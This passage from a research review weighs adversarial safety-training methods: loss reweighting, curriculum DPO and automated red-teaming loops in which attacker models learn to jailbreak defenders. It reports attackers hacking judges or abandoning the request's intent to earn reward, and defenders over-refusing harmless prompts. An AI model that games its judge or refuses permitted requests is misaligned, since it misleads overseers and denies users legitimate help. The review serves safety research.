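$$\max_q\;\sum_i q_iL_i-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q)\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathrm{KL}(q)\le r,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q)=\sum_i q_i\log(Bq_i)$$

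The weights q add up to 1, and KL(q) is zero when they are equal and grows as they become more uneven. The reweighting radius r limits how uneven they can be, and κ adds a small penalty that keeps the calculation stable.

To find the best weights, attach a multiplier λ to the limit on KL(q) and another, ν, to the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero gives

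$$L_i-(\lambda+\kappa)\big(\log(Bq_i)+1\big)-\nu=0$$

Solving for log qᵢ gives Lᵢ/(λ + κ) plus a constant that is the same for every example. Therefore

$$q_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)\big)}$$

Substituting these weights into the objective gives WARDEN's logarithmic loss, with τ = λ + κ. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's parameters is the sum of the individual gradients, each multiplied by qᵢ, so the model's update uses the same weights.

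For three attacked requests with losses of 1, 2 and 4, the weights come out as follows.

| λ + κ | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 4 | KL(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 2.83 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing λ. They kept it fixed, learned it gradually along with the model, or recomputed it for every batch. The last version chooses the λ that minimises

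$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_i\exp\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to λ is r − KL(q), so the solver looks for the λ at which KL(q), the unevenness of the weights, is exactly r. If the weights would be too even at every λ, it sets λ to zero. For r = 0.1, the three losses above give λ + κ = 2.83. This takes very little computation because the losses are already known.

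Recomputing λ matters most late in training, when losses are small. Suppose the three losses fall to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With λ + κ fixed at 5, the weights become 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34, which is almost a plain average. If WARDEN recomputes λ instead, λ + κ shrinks tenfold along with the losses, and the weights stay at 0.19, 0.27 and 0.54. Zhang and colleagues observed that the recomputed λ fell quickly during training.

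### How much does WARDEN help?

On Mistral 7B with CAPO, the average attack success rate was 53.6% with λ fixed at 5, 36.9% with a learned λ and 20.6% with a recomputed λ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weighting has to adapt to each batch. A reweighting radius of about 0.1 worked best. Larger values raised the attack success rate, perhaps because a few very difficult requests then dominated training.

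However, the fixed version did worse than plain CAPO, which uses no reweighting and had an ASR of 44.1%. This is odd because λ = 5 gives nearly equal weights once the losses are small, so the result should have been close to plain CAPO's. Either slightly uneven weights did real harm early in training, or two very similar training runs can differ by about ten points in ASR.

It is just as puzzling that ASR was 17 points lower with the learned λ than with the fixed one. In the published algorithm, each step changes λ by the learning rate times r − KL(q). For this model the learning rate is 0.001 and r is 0.1, so λ can fall by at most 0.0001 per step and would need at least 10,000 steps to get from 5 to 4. An optimiser that rescales its steps could move λ faster, but probably not far enough to change the weights much. Chance differences between runs probably explain much of the gap, and the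 study has no repeated runs to rule them out.

All this makes the fall from 44.1% to 20.6% less convincing, but it is still the largest of these gaps, and ASR fell under all four types of attack. Under GCG, for example, it fell from 55% to 27.5%, or from 22 of the 40 test requests to 11.

The next table compares WARDEN with the baselines that Zhang and colleagues retrained. The last three columns give scores on 40 simple harmless requests. All figures are percentages.

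| Model and base method | ASR, base | ASR, learned λ | ASR, recomputed λ | Harmless, base | Harmless, learned λ | Harmless, recomputed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
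| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |

Both versions lowered ASR wherever the baseline left room for improvement. This consistency is better evidence for WARDEN than any single row, because chance alone would probably have raised ASR in some rows. Part of the benefit could still come from tuning. The team picked r, κ and the treatment of λ separately for each model and base method, with r ranging from 0.05 to 0.8, but left the baselines at their inherited settings. Choosing the best of several noisy runs gives an advantage even if the reweighting has no effect.

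Many of the improvements are also smaller than the difference between two copies of the same baseline. On Llama 3 8B, the CAT model that its developers released had an average ASR of 1.25%, while the retrained copy had 6.25%. Under GCG, the released model failed on one of the 40 requests and the retrained copy failed on nine. Recomputing λ lowered the average to 4.5%, which is better than the retrained copy but worse than the released model. For MixAT, the only baselines are released models. Adding WARDEN lowered ASR from 1.25% to zero on Zephyr and from 3.1% to 1.25% on Llama 3, so the two methods differ by a handful of successful attacks.

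The losses on harmless requests are too large to be explained by the small test set. With CAPO on Zephyr, recomputing λ lowered the score from 97.5% to 47.5%, a difference of 20 requests out of 40. It also halved the ASR, but the model became so much less useful that this is not evidence of a better trade-off. Zhang and colleagues describe over-refusal as an occasional problem and give Llama 3 as the main exception, but the drop on Zephyr is larger.

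On Llama 3, CAT with a learned λ reached an ASR of zero, but its harmless score fell from 100% to 65%. The learning rate for λ was 0.00001 in that run, so λ would still have been about 4.9 after 10,000 steps, and the run was very close to one with λ fixed at 5. The uneven weights may still have caused the over-refusal, since CAT's losses can differ more between requests than CAPO's do. The low score may instead have been due to chance, since the two copies of plain CAT on this model scored 85% and 100% on the same harmless requests.

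The Mistral result with CAPO is the strongest evidence for WARDEN, because the attack success rate more than halved and the harmless score fell by one request.

### Sampling vulnerable examples more often

Another way to give an example more weight is to train on it more often. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* to protect a model's refusals from later fine-tuning. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need this protection because even a little harmful data can undo the safety training. The attack in this setting perturbs the model's parameters instead of its input, and no jailbreak is involved.

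The team first fine-tuned a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. They then checked which safety examples the model "forgot", meaning that it had given a safe answer before and a harmful one at some point during fine-tuning. Examples that it ever forgot went into a vulnerable group and the rest into an invulnerable one. The main safety training then goes as follows:

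1. Draw one of the two groups at random, starting with equal chances, and take a batch from it.
2. Shift the model's parameters by a fixed distance α in the direction that most quickly raises the loss on that batch.
3. Divide the resulting loss by the chance of drawing that group, and raise the group's chance for next time accordingly.
4. Update the model.

For example, suppose the vulnerable group has a 50% chance of being sampled and its loss is 2. The score is 2 / 0.5 = 4. With a step size of 0.1, the group's chance is multiplied by exp(0.4) and then rescaled, which gives about 60%. A group with a lower loss gets a smaller increase when it is sampled, so over time training favours whichever group is doing worse.

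The paper calls its perturbations "group-dependent", but only their direction depends on the group. Every perturbation is scaled to the same length α, so attack strength does not adapt. The perturbation rate rises from 0% to 100% over training, on the same schedule for both groups.

In a test on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the team fine-tuned the safety-trained model on film reviews with 10% harmful data. The model then gave harmful answers to 20.0% of harmful instructions, compared with 26.4% for a version trained without groups and 32.9% for one given ordinary safety training. The result without groups suggests that about half the benefit came from something other than sampling. Sampling by a fixed rule that corrects for the groups' unequal sizes gave 28.6%, and training on the vulnerable group alone gave 29.3%.

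As with WARDEN on Mistral, a fixed emphasis on difficult examples did slightly worse than no emphasis, and an emphasis that adapted during training did better. This may be because examples stop being difficult once the model has learned them, but training with a fixed rule still spends time on them. However, neither study repeated its runs, and the fixed rules may just have been badly tuned.

### Ordering safety data by difficulty

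In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed when a model sees each example. They trained with DPO, without attacks, on about 7,400 prompts, each with a safe response for the model to prefer and an unsafe one.

To score the difficulty of an example, they let the untrained model answer the prompt and compared its answer with the two responses. A small language model turned all three texts into embeddings, and the score was

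$$m=\cos(\text{answer},\,\text{safe response})-\cos(\text{answer},\,\text{unsafe response})$$

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, m is 0.3 and the example counts as easy. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, m is −0.3 and it counts as hard. The team scored each example once, before training, and sorted the data from easy to hard.

The full method, Staged-Competence, splits the sorted data into three equal stages. Each stage starts training on its easiest examples and gradually adds harder ones. After a fraction s of the stage, the pool contains about a fraction √s of the stage's examples, so half are available a quarter of the way through and 71% at the halfway point. After each stage, the current model replaces the reference model, which is the copy DPO uses to measure how far training has moved the model.

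The control was standard DPO on the same data in random order, with the same number of training steps except on one model. Three other methods each used part of the full recipe. The team trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B three times with each method, starting from versions whose safety training had been removed. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the three models. The harmful-prompt column covers three public test sets. A prefill attack forces the model to begin its answer with the opening words of a harmful one.

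| Method | Order of the data | Reference model | Harmful prompts | Prefill | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5 | 45.3 | 23.9 |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3 | 40.8 | 18.9 |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | Fixed | 13.9 | 33.2 | 14.6 |
| Curri-DPO | Three sorted stages, random within each | Updated | 19.1 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Staged-Competence | Three sorted stages, growing pool within each | Updated | 9.9 | 22.6 | 8.8 |

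The three training runs make this stronger evidence than WARDEN's. Staged-Competence had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and harmful-prompt test set. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed below 2%, and the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by one to three points. The benefit varied a lot between models. On harmful prompts, it was 25 points for Qwen but only 8 for each of the other two. With a larger, noisier dataset, Qwen's rate fell from 58.5% to 23.2%, while Llama's fell only from 72.2% to 65.6%.

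The row for Sequential training is the cleanest test of order because only the order of examples differs from standard DPO. This change lowered the rate on harmful prompts by about 4 points, less than a third of the full method's gain. There was no training run from hard to easy, so we don't know whether easy examples have to come first or whether grouping similar examples is enough.

Updating the reference model may also help for reasons unrelated to difficulty. DPO's gradient shrinks as the model moves away from its reference in the intended direction. When the scaled difference between the two reaches 3, for example, the gradient is about a tenth of what it was at the start. Replacing the reference resets the difference to zero, so the gradient starts at full size three times instead of once. Kumar and colleagues did see sudden jumps in the model's preference for safe responses whenever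 a new stage began. The study has no control that uses three stages of randomly chosen examples with the same reference updates, which would show how much this effect contributes.

The growing pool brought the largest gain of any single change, and it also changes the weight of each example. If training draws evenly from the pool, an example at position d in the sorted data (0 for the easiest and 1 for the hardest) can appear only after a fraction d² of the training. Its expected number of appearances, relative to standard DPO, is then

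$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}}=2(1-d)$$

The easiest examples therefore appear twice as often as under standard DPO, and the hardest 10% appear only about a tenth as often. Sqrt-Competence does this across the whole dataset and Staged-Competence does it within each stage, so both largely skip some of the hardest examples.

This is the opposite of what WARDEN does, yet both studies report more robust models. They may not be measuring the same kind of difficulty. A high loss in WARDEN means the attack is working on the current model, whereas a low m in the curriculum means the original model's answer resembled the unsafe response, which may depend as much on wording as on danger. Some of the "hard" examples may also be mislabelled. The team used GPT-4o-mini to filter the data, and when they checked it against human labels on other responses, it labelled 13 of 112 unsafe ones as safe. Skipping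 mislabelled examples would help regardless of the order of the rest. Training in random order, with each example appearing as often as it does in the curriculum, would separate the effect of weight from the effect of order.

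## How do automated red-teaming loops set difficulty?

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. In an automated red-teaming loop, a language model writes the attacks. Nobody sets a radius or a number of attack steps, so the difficulty depends on how skilled the attacking model is at that moment. A typical round goes like this:

1. The attacker gets a seed, such as a plainly worded harmful request, and rewrites it to get past the defender's safeguards.
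2. The defender, which is the model the developers want to make safer, answers.
3. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attacker earns reward for harmful answers and the defender for safe ones. Some loops update both models together, and others take turns or update only one.

A fixed attacker succeeds less often as the defender improves, but one that also learns can keep up without a difficulty schedule. The attacker writes a new attack for each seed, but this only partly sets strength per example because most loops don't strengthen the attack on seeds that the defender handles well.

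### Why middling difficulty teaches the most

Several loops use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Each output i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the defender answers one attack eight times, and each safe answer gets a reward of 1 and each harmful answer gets 0. If four answers are safe, those four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. If seven are safe, the harmful one gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If all eight are safe, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the defender learns nothing. The same happens if all eight are harmful, even though this is the attack the defender most needs to learn from.

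If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of K answers has mixed outcomes is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, use this formula for attackers, which likewise learn nothing from targets they never beat. For a group of eight, it gives:

| Chance that the attack works | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
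|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of mixed outcomes | 8% | 34% | 83% | 99% | 83% | 34% |

The attacks therefore don't need to work exactly half the time, because any success rate between 20% and 80% gives a mixed group at least 83% of the time with groups of 8. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed. At p = 0.05, a group of 32 is mixed 81% of the time, but it takes four times as many answers as a group of 8.

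The attack success rate has to be middling on individual prompts, not just on average. If half the attacks always work and the other half never do, the overall rate is 50%, but no group of responses to the same prompt contains both successes and failures. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had nearly the same problem. It used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 800 plain harmful requests, which the model already refused, and about 800 rewritten ones, which it answered. Refusals of the rewritten requests rose from 0% to only 48%.

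To get further, they sampled many answers to each rewritten request at a high temperature, which makes the answers more varied, and kept the best refusal. If none of the answers was a refusal, another model wrote one. They then fine-tuned the defender to copy these refusals. Copying a target answer works even on an attack that always succeeds, so the argument for medium-difficulty attacks applies to group-based rewards, not to the refusal training most of the earlier methods use.

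Some loops avoid the problem in other ways. A judge that picks the better of two answers can give a signal even when both are safe. A loop can also compare each reward with the average over the whole batch, which almost always contains some successes and some failures. But the defender then gets credit for a safe answer to a very easy attack.

The usual rewards aren't highest at medium difficulty either. The attacker earns the most if it always wins, so attacks stay usefully difficult only while the attacker and defender are fairly evenly matched.

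### Do learning attackers beat fixed ones?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model as both attacker and defender, a setup called self-play. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious. Each role reasons before writing, but the other sees only the final text. The main rewards are zero-sum, so the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Sharing one model should keep the attacker from falling far behind the defender in general ability, a gap that Panfilov and colleagues found makes attacks much less successful.

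The researchers prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The defender can always get a reward of 0 by refusing, so its reward at equilibrium can't be negative. No single prompt can lead to a negative reward either, because the attacker would switch to it. However, "safe" here means whatever the judge scores as safe, and real training may not reach the equilibrium.

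Liu and colleagues report that self-play brought an additional 17.33% improvement in safety over a control model trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. This figure closely matches the average relative improvement over 11 tests on Qwen2.5 14B, and is not a 17-point fall in ASR. Two of the tests measure how often the model answers harmless prompts. On one test, harmful answers fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. Without that test, the average is about 9%.

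The unweighted average attack success rate across the six tests that measure it fell from 13.8% to 10.5%. Two-thirds of that drop came from one test, WildJailbreak.

Both models in this comparison also trained on ordinary conversations to keep their answers useful. Without those conversations, self-play had a larger advantage, with an average ASR of 7.0% compared with 13.7% for the fixed attacks. But self-play used about 50% more training samples, which may explain part of the gap.

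Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and defender, because they think a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum reward, because it lets the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful seed only if the defender complies, and on a harmless seed only if the defender deflects the request, so it can't win by causing gibberish.

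The control with a fixed attacker is a closer comparison than Self-RedTeam's control. The fixed attacker learns the required output format but never learns to jailbreak the defender. It still writes new attacks throughout training, and the judge is the same.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compared a learning attacker with a fixed one in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*. In their method, APL, the attacker writes eight versions of each prompt, and the defender trains on the most effective one. This is a simple way to choose a stronger attack for each example, though every prompt gets the same number of attempts.

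The table gives ASR as a percentage for all three comparisons. DAN is a collection of role-play jailbreaks, and the few-shot attack generates jailbreaks modelled on five successful examples.

| Method and model | Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| | HarmBench jailbreaks | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
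| | DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| | HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| | DAN | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| APL, Mistral 7B | Plain requests | 56.3 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| | Few-shot | 43.8 | 37.5 | 23.8 |
| | GCG | 67.5 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| APL, Llama 3 8B | Plain requests | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| | Few-shot | 17.5 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| | GCG | 16.3 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

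A learning attacker helped on most of these tests and never clearly made results worse, but the size of the benefit varied a lot. In AdvGame, the fixed attacker alone produced at least four-fifths of the total improvement on each test. APL's learning attacker helped a lot on Mistral 7B, but on Llama 3 8B, which was much safer to begin with, it clearly helped only against the few-shot attack.

In AdvGame and APL, the fixed attacker was also unskilled, so these comparisons don't show whether attacks have to change along with the defender or just be stronger. A better control would be to freeze the finished attacker from a joint run and train a new defender against it from the start. If the new defender did just as well as the jointly trained one, the benefit would come from the attacker's skill and not from its adapting during training.

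CHASE gives some idea of how much a defender can learn from a skilled but fixed attacker. In the main experiment, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the attacker once, against the original model, and then trained the defender on the rewrites that had worked. Although the attacks didn't change while the defender learned, the average StrongREJECT score, which measures how convincing and specific the harmful answers are, fell by 43.2% across five kinds of attack.

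The same training on jailbreaks collected with PAIR reduced the score by only 28.6%. Both sets of attacks were fixed, so this difference comes from the attacks themselves, not from adaptation. When the full cycle was repeated, the reduction reached 76.0% by the third round. This suggests that updating the attacker may help too, but the extra cycles also gave the defender more training.

### Retraining the victim to find new attacks

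Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, retrain the defender, which they call the victim, mainly to push the attacker toward new kinds of attack. Their attacker uses a GFlowNet objective, which aims to produce many good prompts instead of only the best one. At the optimum, it writes a prompt x with probability

$$p(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where r is the average probability, according to a classifier, that the victim's answer is harmful, and p_ref keeps the prompts natural. This should produce variety, but a small β still favours the easiest attacks heavily. With β = 0.1, a prompt with a reward of 0.9 comes up about 55 times as often as an equally natural one with a reward of 0.5.

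Active Attacks therefore changes the rewards during training:

1. Train the attacker against the current victim and save the prompts that work.
2. Have the victim write refusals to those prompts, with an explicit instruction to refuse, and fine-tune it on them.
3. Reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its memory of past prompts.
4. Repeat, then fine-tune the final victim on prompts from all the rounds.

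After the victim is retrained, old attacks stop earning reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. Easy weaknesses tend to disappear first, so the search gets harder over time without a preset schedule. The variety of attacks levelled off after five rounds. On a small Qwen model, retraining the victim added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

Active Attacks claims a 400-fold gain in cross-attack success, from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two figures come from different tests. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a victim trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, while ordinary GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a victim trained with Active Attacks. The ratio is so large mostly because the second figure is close to zero.

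A more useful comparison is with the same GFlowNet attacker trained with the same number of reward queries against a victim that never changes. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four victims on 1,024 prompts from each method. On average, the victims resisted 99.7% of test attacks after training on prompts from Active Attacks and 91.0% after training on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet. However, the test attacks came from the methods compared, including Active Attacks. This gives each method an advantage on its own kind of prompt, so the gap could be smaller on an independent test.

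The comparison also changes two things at once, because Active Attacks both retrains the victim and resets the attacker. Resetting the attacker against an unchanged victim would show how much of the new variety comes from the reset alone. The reset alone might add little variety, since the new attacker could easily find the same weaknesses again.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker that finds one reliable attack has little incentive to find another. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods usually produced attacks that were either varied or effective, but not both. Yun and colleagues' ordinary GFlowNet attacker, for example, kept asking for someone's home address in slightly different words.

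Liu and colleagues measured this collapse in variety by sorting attacks into 35 tactics. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, where the defender trains too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, probably because the defender eventually learns to block any tactic the attacker overuses.

More varied attacks don't always produce a safer defender, so measuring variety can't replace testing the defender. Self-play without private reasoning had the least varied attacks of the versions Liu and colleagues compared. Yet on Qwen2.5 14B, its average attack success rate (ASR) over the six tests was 7.9%, lower than the full method's 10.5%. Private reasoning may still be worth including because it made the model more willing to answer harmless prompts, especially on Llama.

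### Fooling the judge

Either side can earn reward without doing what the developers want. An attacker can drop the harmful part of a request and still earn a reward for getting an answer. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the original intent. Self-RedTeam gives the attacker a separate reward for keeping that intent. In AdvGame, a rewrite that changes the meaning always loses to one that keeps it.

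CHASE multiplies two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for how well the answer fulfils the original request. Suppose one attack scores 0.9 for getting past the defender and 0.1 for fulfilling the request, while another scores 0.5 for both. Both attacks average 0.5, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25. Markasserithodi and colleagues say that multiplying removes the incentive to drift away from the request. The design is sensible, but the main experiments don't compare it with adding the scores.

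On 100 examples, the intent judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of three human raters. This shows that the judge works on ordinary examples, but not that it still works after many training steps in which an attacker searches for its mistakes.

The strongest evidence on judge hacking comes from AdvGame. Its judge compares two answers and picks the better one, because language models tend to be better at comparing answers than at scoring them. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each answer separately, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak, even though the rewards recorded during training looked better. Those rewards came from a different judge, so the training curves aren't directly comparable, but good scores in training and bad results on other tests are what we would expect from judge hacking.

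Liu and colleagues checked whether Self-RedTeam's improvements held up under other judges. They trained one model with the judge Qwen3Guard and tested it with WildGuard, the judge they normally used for training. This model did better than the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 tests. Attack success rate (ASR) also fell in tests that used other judges. The model is therefore unlikely to have just learned one judge's quirks, though different judges may still make some of the same mistakes.

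APL does without an outside judge. It scores an attack by how much it raises the defender's probability of giving a known bad answer instead of a known good one:

$$R=\log\frac{p_{\text{def}}(\hat y\mid x')}{p_{\text{def}}(y\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\hat y\mid x')}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x')}$$

Here x′ is the rewritten prompt, ŷ is the bad answer and y is the good one. The second term subtracts part of the prompt's effect on the original model, so the attacker gets a higher reward for weaknesses specific to the current defender.

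On Mistral 7B, this score led to lower ASR than a trained reward model on three of four attacks, but the result depends heavily on α. When answers were compared for harmlessness, APL with α = 0.2 beat the original model on 83.3% of prompts, while the version with the reward model did so on 76.7%. The other five values of α gave between 65% and 75%, all worse than the reward model. The test used only 60 prompts, so the success at α = 0.2 may be partly luck. The formula also doesn't measure whether the rewritten prompt keeps the original request, so the attacker could raise its score by changing the question.

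### Cycling and forgetting

A defender may lose its resistance to one attack while learning to resist another. The attacker can then keep switching between the two, and the defender gets no safer overall. One remedy is to keep earlier attacks in the training data, as Howe and colleagues did with their growing pool of attacks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, built a more selective version called Safety Self-Play. One model plays both roles, starting from 5,000 harmful requests. If the defender gives a bad enough answer, the attack goes into a pool for later training. If the attacker does badly, the original request goes into a second pool so that it can try again. The method chooses what to replay by giving each item i the score

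$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where r̄ᵢ is the latest reward on the item, nᵢ is how often the method has replayed it, N is the number of items in the pool, and c sets how much to favour items that have had few replays.

For example, in a pool of 100 items with c = 0.5, suppose attack A still defeats the defender completely after three replays. The defender's reward on A is 0, so A's score is 1.54. Attack B has a reward of 0.4 but hasn't been replayed yet, so its score is 1.67 and it is replayed first. If B's reward stays the same, its score then drops to 1.36 and A is replayed next. An item leaves the pool once the defender's reward on it is high enough.

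Replaying an old attack makes it count more in training but doesn't make it stronger, so for the defender this is a form of example weighting. For the attacker it is closer to per-example strength, because requests on which earlier attacks failed get more attempts. The method doesn't recheck attacks after they leave the pool, so if the defender later becomes vulnerable to one again, the attacker has to rediscover it.

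The next table gives the average ASR in per cent over six kinds of attack, calculated from the published results. The middle columns give the ASR with one part of the method removed.

| Model | Original | Separate attacker and defender | No replay | Replay without the selection rule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 81.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
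| Llama 3 8B | 68.4 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral | 74.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Replay lowered ASR by only a further one to three points, so nearly all of the improvement came without it. On Mistral, the selection rule made almost no difference. The paper gives two different figures, 5.1% and 10.1%, for the full method against one of the attacks on Vicuna, so differences of a point or two may not mean much. The paper doesn't include a version with a fixed attacker, so we can't tell from these results whether the attacker needed to learn.

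In this experiment, sharing one model between the attacker and defender worked better than using two, the opposite of what Paulus and colleagues would expect. AdvGame beat Self-RedTeam in their tests, but the two methods also differ in their judge, reward and training algorithm, so it is still unclear whether the attacker and defender should share a model.

AdvGame's remedy for instability is to generate attacks and answers with a running average of each model's recent weights. This makes each opponent change more slowly, so neither side can overreact to the other's latest move. (The printed formula gives 95% of the weight to the newest version, which would hardly average anything. Keeping 95% of the old average is the usual convention and fits the results better.)

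Without averaging, ASR rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. Freezing the attacker had a much smaller effect, so a stable loop may matter more than a learning attacker. However, this doesn't show that cycling caused the increase. To test for cycling, researchers could save the attacker at regular intervals and run every saved version against the final defender. If the defender resisted the latest attacker but failed against an earlier one, it would have forgotten a defense it had learned.

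Active Attacks deals with forgetting by training the final victim on attacks from every round together, instead of using the victim trained on the rounds in sequence. This should help, but the main experiments don't test it separately.

### How OpenAI chooses attacks

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI chooses attacks for training the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read web pages and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI keeps training new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. This focuses training on known weaknesses. But if the training uses group-based rewards, the agent would learn nothing from attacks that succeed every time, and OpenAI doesn't say which kind of training it uses.

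The second is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training it through self-play against a varied group of defenders, which learned at the same time. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks, so the difficulty adapted during its training. OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6 only after that training had ended.

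OpenAI used earlier, weaker versions of GPT-Red in the same way for each of its main models since GPT-5.3, so the attacker has become stronger with each release. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model trained against a weaker attacker, or against an attacker that kept learning alongside the model.

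## Does stronger training make models refuse harmless requests?

Adversarial training often makes language models refuse harmless requests, and they can refuse more than half of the prompts in tests designed to provoke such refusals. It is less clear how much of this comes from attack strength, because researchers rarely change strength alone and count the harmless requests a model refuses.

### Measuring over-refusal

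The best-known test of over-refusal, *XSTest* (2023), has 250 handwritten harmless prompts. Many contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, the test also has matching unsafe prompts, so a model that reacts only to keywords will do badly on one set or the other. The usual score is the share of harmless prompts the model answers.

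OR-Bench is a larger set of harmless prompts that look harmful. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) ran it on 21 models, which refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts. These rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests, so safety doesn't have to come with over-refusal. But the models differ in many ways, and the result doesn't show how stronger training would affect a given model. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) generates test prompts automatically by having a language model add loaded words to an instruction while keeping it harmless.

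Many papers rely instead on general knowledge tests such as MMLU, which mostly miss the problem. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation with a user, and a model may refuse only when that formatting is present. Zephyr trained with R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above ordinary Zephyr, but answered only 42.5% of 40 simple harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", probably because its harmful training requests were mostly blunt commands. Adding the chat template to MMLU helps only a little, because exam questions don't look much like harmful requests. With the template, the same model refused 308 of 5,700 questions, or about 5%.

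The 40 requests, which later papers on CAT also use, can reveal a large problem but not a small one. Each request changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, so the 99% that the paper reports for one model isn't possible. A model that refuses 5% of such requests would still get a perfect score about 13% of the time, since 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13. Most of the requests are also very easy, such as asking how to bake a chocolate cake.

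XSTest is more precise, but its scores depend on the grader. Hu and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B answered 66% of the harmless prompts, while Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, report 80% for the same model. This 14-point gap is as large as many of the effects researchers are trying to measure, so only comparisons within a single paper are very useful.

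### Why refusal spreads

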